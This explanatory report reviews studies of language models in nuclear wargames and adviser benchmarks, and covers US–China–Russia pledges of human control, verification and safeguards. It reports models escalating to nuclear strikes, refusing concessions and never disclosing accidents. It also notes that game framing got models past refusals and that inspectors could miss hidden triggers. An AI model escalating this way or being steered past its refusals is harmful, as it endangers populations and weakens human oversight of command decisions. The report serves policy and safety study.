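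GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions. The figure was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one game, GPT-3.5 planned a full nuclear attack to remove the threat from a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models absorbed a bias from academic writing, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. The game also encouraged conflict, because even in the neutral scenario some countries had instructions to expand their territory.

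In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had models and national-security experts play the same game, a crisis between the United States and China with two moves and no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or simply asked for the team's decision. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, which is true of some of the models' choices but omits the agreement on about half of the actions.

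### Payne's tournament

For his 2026 study, Payne ran 21 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Each turn had three stages. The model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action, even a warning, carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

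| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on Payne's scale, so a model that only made the threat would still be counted as reaching that level.

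GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. In the nine open-ended games, it rarely went beyond nuclear signalling, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In the 12 games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it always reached the level of tactical nuclear use, and it won six of its eight games against the other models. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

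Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another, and that safety tests should therefore vary the time pressure. He concedes that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. One scenario's briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive, and another's said that defeat would destroy the regime. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadlines also marked the end of a game, so the results provide little evidence of how a model would advise a president with seven minutes to decide.

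All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that favoured striking first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited a model to consider telling its opponent that an escalation was unintended, but none did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Schelling had wanted governments to prepare ways of proving their innocence after such an accident.

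Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. The option of backing down keeps some of the crises Powell analyses stable, and an adviser that never suggested it would hide that option.

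Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to capitulate, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could win by launching alone, whereas a real enemy with a second-strike capability would retaliate.

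Payne anticipated the objection that his Cold War briefings had steered the models. He answers that the models needed a recognisable setting, that each played both sides, and that identical briefings produced very different behaviour. This is a good defence of his findings about how the models differ, but a weaker one for behaviour they shared, such as refusing to concede, because he warned the models in several briefings that backing down would be disastrous.

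### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the role of adviser. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision systems. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses.

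In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, an extreme case of entanglement. The model must recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. In the published example, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat. The table shows the results for all escalation scenarios.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
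|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |

Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23 per cent of GLM's, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin does not explain the gap. A model's answers in crisis scenarios were also a poor predictor of its answers on arms control. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but advised against cooperating in 69 per cent of its arms control answers.

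Across all eight models, the five answers matched on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. If a model recommended a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question, an official who asked five times would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing that advice at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20 per cent for an official who asked once. An official who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

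The models' recommendations varied widely depending on which country's leader was in the role. On average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 9.6 per cent of answers for the United States, 12.3 per cent for China, 16.9 per cent for Russia and 31.1 per cent for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different doctrines and some do threaten early nuclear use. But an American analyst might use a model in the role of Russia's leader to predict what Russia would do. GLM recommended nuclear threats or use in 28 per cent of answers for Russia, compared with 13 per cent for the United States. If that exaggerated Russian intentions, it would raise the American estimate of the chance of attack, which in Schelling's calculation strengthens the case for striking first.

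Changing the wording had a smaller effect, and only on some models. The researchers added one sentence describing the situation as a threat to the country's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points.

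In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent 2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues used only English.

### Making a model less escalatory

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can reduce escalation themselves. They reran the neutral version of the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They made one change at a time, either lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, or adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

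| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, though the ten original games had included only about six. Some escalation remained under every version.

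Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test of the method, because they expected it to escalate more than the models of 2024. It does not seem to have escalated more. Its starting score of 6.37 was below the neutral-scenario averages of GPT-4 (9.8) and GPT-3.5 (20.9), although above those of Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. The method may work less well on a model that escalates more.

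If one sentence can halve a model's escalation score, a different sentence could presumably raise it, and the official who reads the advice may never see the instructions behind it. A low temperature setting makes answers more repeatable but does not improve the advice. In the 2026 benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that escalation is sometimes the right choice, and that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

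### How far the results carry over

A multiple-choice test may force a model to pick an answer it would not otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues defend the format because it lets them change one thing at a time, and because military planners also present leaders with a short list of options. They checked the format by repeating a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose this in 19 per cent of escalation answers, but most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list. On arms control, the models rejected the list in 14 of 24 answers, always in favour of conditional cooperation. The format therefore seems to distort the arms control results more than the escalation results.

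The set-up of a simulation can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers when it acted as an adviser, but it deliberately chose nuclear strikes at least twice in 14 games when it played a leader in Payne's tournament. The number of turns cannot explain this difference, because a one-in-10,000 chance per turn would give only a 0.2 per cent chance over a 20-turn game. The role, the history of the game and the reward for winning probably explain much of it.

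None of these tests had real stakes, though Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not reveal that the game was a simulation. Payne thinks models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, which would also be a reason to distrust their advice in a real crisis. Touchent found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was a move in an academic game. Games may therefore overstate how willing a model would be to advise an official who asked directly. The finding also shows how easily a user could get round a refusal.

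The biggest problem is that there are no human results for comparison. A nuclear threat in 15 per cent of answers might be reckless or cautious, depending on what experts would recommend in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers, because experts disagree so sharply that the study would have needed a wide range of them, but they list this as future research. The earlier human wargame on threatened command systems cannot serve as the comparison, because its rules and scenarios were too different from Payne's. Payne adds that history is also a weak baseline, because nuclear weapons have existed for only 80 years.

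Developers have since replaced many of the tested models. Payne expected this, but he points out that the three models he tested behaved much like earlier versions from the same companies had in a 2025 study of simpler games. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious and limit their findings to the exact versions they tested. They also warn that a government's own system, with its particular instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the underlying model, and they recommend independent tests of each such system.

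## Since 2022: pledges of human control and how they could be checked

Governments with nuclear weapons have responded to worries about AI mainly by promising to keep people in control. Some promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others cover every important step that leads up to it. The table lists the main promises, along with two appeals from countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

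| Date | Who | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, whatever use it makes of AI |
| Mid-2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | The same, for a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
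| December 2024 | US Congress | The steps that carry out a president's nuclear order |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly (appeal) | Nuclear command systems that use AI |
| November 2026 | United States and China, by an American account | Military decisions that involve AI |
| December 2026 | Members of the nuclear ban treaty (appeal) | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning |

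### Statements from 2022 to 2025

The three Western powers made their joint promise in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the main phrase that October. Because the phrase includes the word "informing", the promise extends to warning and intelligence work, such as assessing satellite data and briefing the president, that informs his decision. It allows AI in both warning and intelligence but requires a person to take part.

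In February 2023, the United States included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but the final version that November omitted it.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the sentence, which does not mention the information used to make that decision.

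A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred federal money for any AI system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence authorisation act for 2025 instead made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. This policy is weaker than the proposed spending ban, which would have stopped the Pentagon from buying such a system.

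Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 one. Its doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. This implies a human choice, but the doctrine sets no limits on what software may do beforehand. Russian diplomats argue that existing international law is enough to govern military AI. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general.

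The 2025 General Assembly resolution dealt specifically with nuclear command. About 115 countries supported it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The American vote left the American pledge in place but showed that Washington was unwilling to turn it into a shared standard on the resolution's terms.

### The summits of 2026

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. The American text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term. Neither text defines an incident, so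 it is unclear whether a fault in missile-warning software would count.

According to Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The American position is less clear, because ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both sides announced faster work on military crisis communications but cites China's foreign ministry for the memorandum.

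China's commerce ministry told reporters on 24 September that China and the United States had held the first round of the AI dialogue during recent trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next round was due in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover methods of testing AI and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the second round took place or whether the channel is working.

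On 20 November, Bessent described a further understanding between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second statement covers only major operations, whereas the first covers every military decision.

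This understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it includes conventional war, but looser because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The details come from Bessent. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November is better documented. The Chinese government posted the full text as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the American government posted the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI.

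They also set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the promised dialogue also has no venue or agenda, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev in 1987 welcomed a finished agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

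On 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the risks, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and the treaty does not bind them.

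### What the pledges leave out

Suppose software merges the data from several sensors, reports a 91 per cent chance of attack and drafts three responses. The president receives them with four and a half minutes left and picks one. This would satisfy the Lima statement, because a person made the decision. It would probably satisfy the 2022 promise too, if an officer had looked at the software's report before passing it on.

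Even the Soviet Perimeter system might satisfy Bessent's version, since by most accounts officers in a bunker had to launch the command rockets. The pledges do not specify how much such officers must know or whether they must be free to refuse.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) makes a similar objection. Its author, Isabelle Williams, doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they need it to keep up. Either could happen without anyone breaking a pledge.

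The Lima statement also leaves out decisions that come before nuclear use. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines because of a computer fault, without any order from the president. An AI system that recommended such an alert, or the dispersal of mobile missiles, could alarm the other side long before anyone considered a launch.

There is still a case for promises that cover only the launch decision. China might not have agreed in 2024 to a statement that also covered its warning systems, which it was still building. A ban on AI in warning would also rule out helpful uses, such as software that matches a radar track with a notice of a research rocket. Most leaders want to make the launch decision themselves, so they are likely to keep the narrower promise even if nobody can check.

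### Why software is harder to inspect than silos

A country that wanted to cheat on missile limits had to hide large objects for a long time. Silos take months to build and satellites can photograph them, which is how outsiders found China's new missile fields. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could also visit a base and count the warheads on a chosen missile.

Software has no visible size or location, and a government could show inspectors one version and install another after they left. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, partly solves this problem. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so inspectors could record the hash and later check that the file was still the same. But they would also have to confirm that the computer was running that file and that no second computer was connected to the missiles.

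Inspectors could not usually tell from reading an AI system's file how it would respond to a new situation, because a machine-learning model consists largely of numbers set during training. They would have to test it. If they ran 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios and saw no forbidden behaviour, they could be 95 per cent confident that it occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenarios, because a system that failed at that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing every test. They would probably still miss a hidden instruction triggered only by one particular message.

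Thorough testing would also endanger the country under inspection. It would show an enemy what the warning system accepts as evidence of an attack, and the enemy could then plan one that the software would dismiss. Governments therefore have good reason to refuse such testing, even if they are keeping their promises.

Physical arrangements are easier to check. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, as China has long done with most of its own, software cannot launch a nuclear attack within minutes, because people must first mount the warheads, and that work is visible. Inspectors could also watch two officers turn their keys, but they could not easily rule out a circuit that bypassed the keys.

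### Safeguards a country can adopt alone

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A government could adopt several possible safeguards without an agreement, to protect itself from its own mistakes.

**Fail-safe reviews** are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress ordered one in the defence authorisation act for 2022. A review could find unplanned connections, such as the one that put test data on NORAD's live screens in 1979. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed countries to hold reviews that cover AI.

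The main burden of a review is expert time. Williams notes that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviewers also need access to closely guarded systems, and the commands that run those systems may resist granting it. Software changes quickly, too. If a developer updates a program twice a year and the reviewers come every five years, they will examine about one version in ten. Requiring a new review for every major update would help, but would slow urgent security repairs.

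A government could keep AI out of the steps where an error would do the most harm, such as declaring that an attack is under way, verifying the president's order and unlocking the weapons. This would protect against failures that a model's designers did not foresee. The rule would need to define AI clearly, because warning systems have used ordinary software since the 1950s. It could allow programs that follow fixed rules, which engineers can trace step by step, and exclude models that learn from examples.

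The rule would give up any improvement that AI could bring to those steps. Commanders who want faster assessments would probably accept it for launching but not for warning. The rule could also fail if an officer who uses no AI himself relies on a report that a chatbot wrote. Shanahan's proposal to require disclosure of generative AI in such reports would address this problem, and might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship sooner. Disclosure would take little effort, but it depends on analysts admitting what they used.

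A second warning system without AI could send sensor data to the command posts through separate computers. Officers could then compare the two systems, as officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon did in 1979.

The benefit depends on how separate the two paths are. In the first section's example, two independent sensors that each gave a false report on one day in 1,000 would both do so on one day in a million. But if 5 per cent of the first system's errors also affected the second, because the two shared a sensor or a data link, both would be wrong on about one day in 20,000, or once every 55 years. Separate equipment is expensive to build and staff. Planners who fear missing a real attack may also object, because a disagreement between the two paths could delay the response.

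Before a warning program enters service, engineers could test it on recordings or reconstructions of four past false alarms: the simulated attack data of 1979, the random missile counts of 1980, the sunlight mistaken for missile launches in 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. This would catch a program that repeated a known mistake. They should also test it on simulations of real attacks, since a program that always reported "no attack" would pass every false-alarm test.

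There are too few cases to prove much. A program that correctly rejected 20 different false alarms could still fail on up to about 14 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. Passing would be even weaker evidence if the developers had used the same cases in training, so the testers would have to keep some cases secret from them. Reconstructing old sensor data would take work, and warning commands would be reluctant to release records that reveal what their sensors can detect. Sharing the records with a rival would be even harder, though each country could use its own.

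**A minimum time to decide.** A government could require several minutes to pass between the president's first briefing and any launch based only on warning. This would give advisers time to question the software and make it harder for a president to approve its recommendation automatically. On the timetable in the first section, seven minutes are available in an ICBM attack and four and a half in an attack from a nearby submarine, so a five-minute minimum would fit only the ICBM case and a ten-minute minimum would fit neither.

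A long minimum decision time therefore means accepting that silo missiles may be lost before the president can use them. Supporters of launching on warning would object, and so would anyone who doubts that the president would survive to give the order. Losing the missiles would matter less to a country with secure submarines and good communications. A milder rule would keep the existing deadline and give the leader any minutes that faster software saves. Military planners could easily undo this by using those minutes for a later radar check or a longer launch procedure.

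### Safeguards that need the other side

In exchanges on doctrine, the three governments could explain to each other what they mean by human control, which alert measures are automatic and whether software can raise an alert level. This would address the separate danger that one side wrongly believes another has automated its forces and prepares to strike first as a result. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could cover these questions if the governments put AI on its agenda.

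The talks would require few resources, but honest answers might reveal weaknesses in command. China, which relies partly on uncertainty to protect its forces, has usually been the most reluctant to give details. Officials would also be unable to verify most of what they heard. But if they later saw behaviour that contradicted an explanation, they would know what to ask about.

**Hotlines.** A direct link lets a government explain an accident after it happens, and the AI incident channel and the military memorandum could complement each other in doing this. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese military network, for example, Washington could report the fault before Beijing mistook it for the start of an attack. This approach has limits, since China's defence minister declined to use the older telephone link between the two defence ministries after the 2023 balloon incident.

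Equipment and staff are cheap, but China has a political objection. Its officials have long suspected that crisis channels encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China. A message is also weak evidence by itself, and would be more convincing alongside something the other side could see, such as bombers returning to base. The two militaries could agree on such signals in their memorandum and practise them before a crisis.
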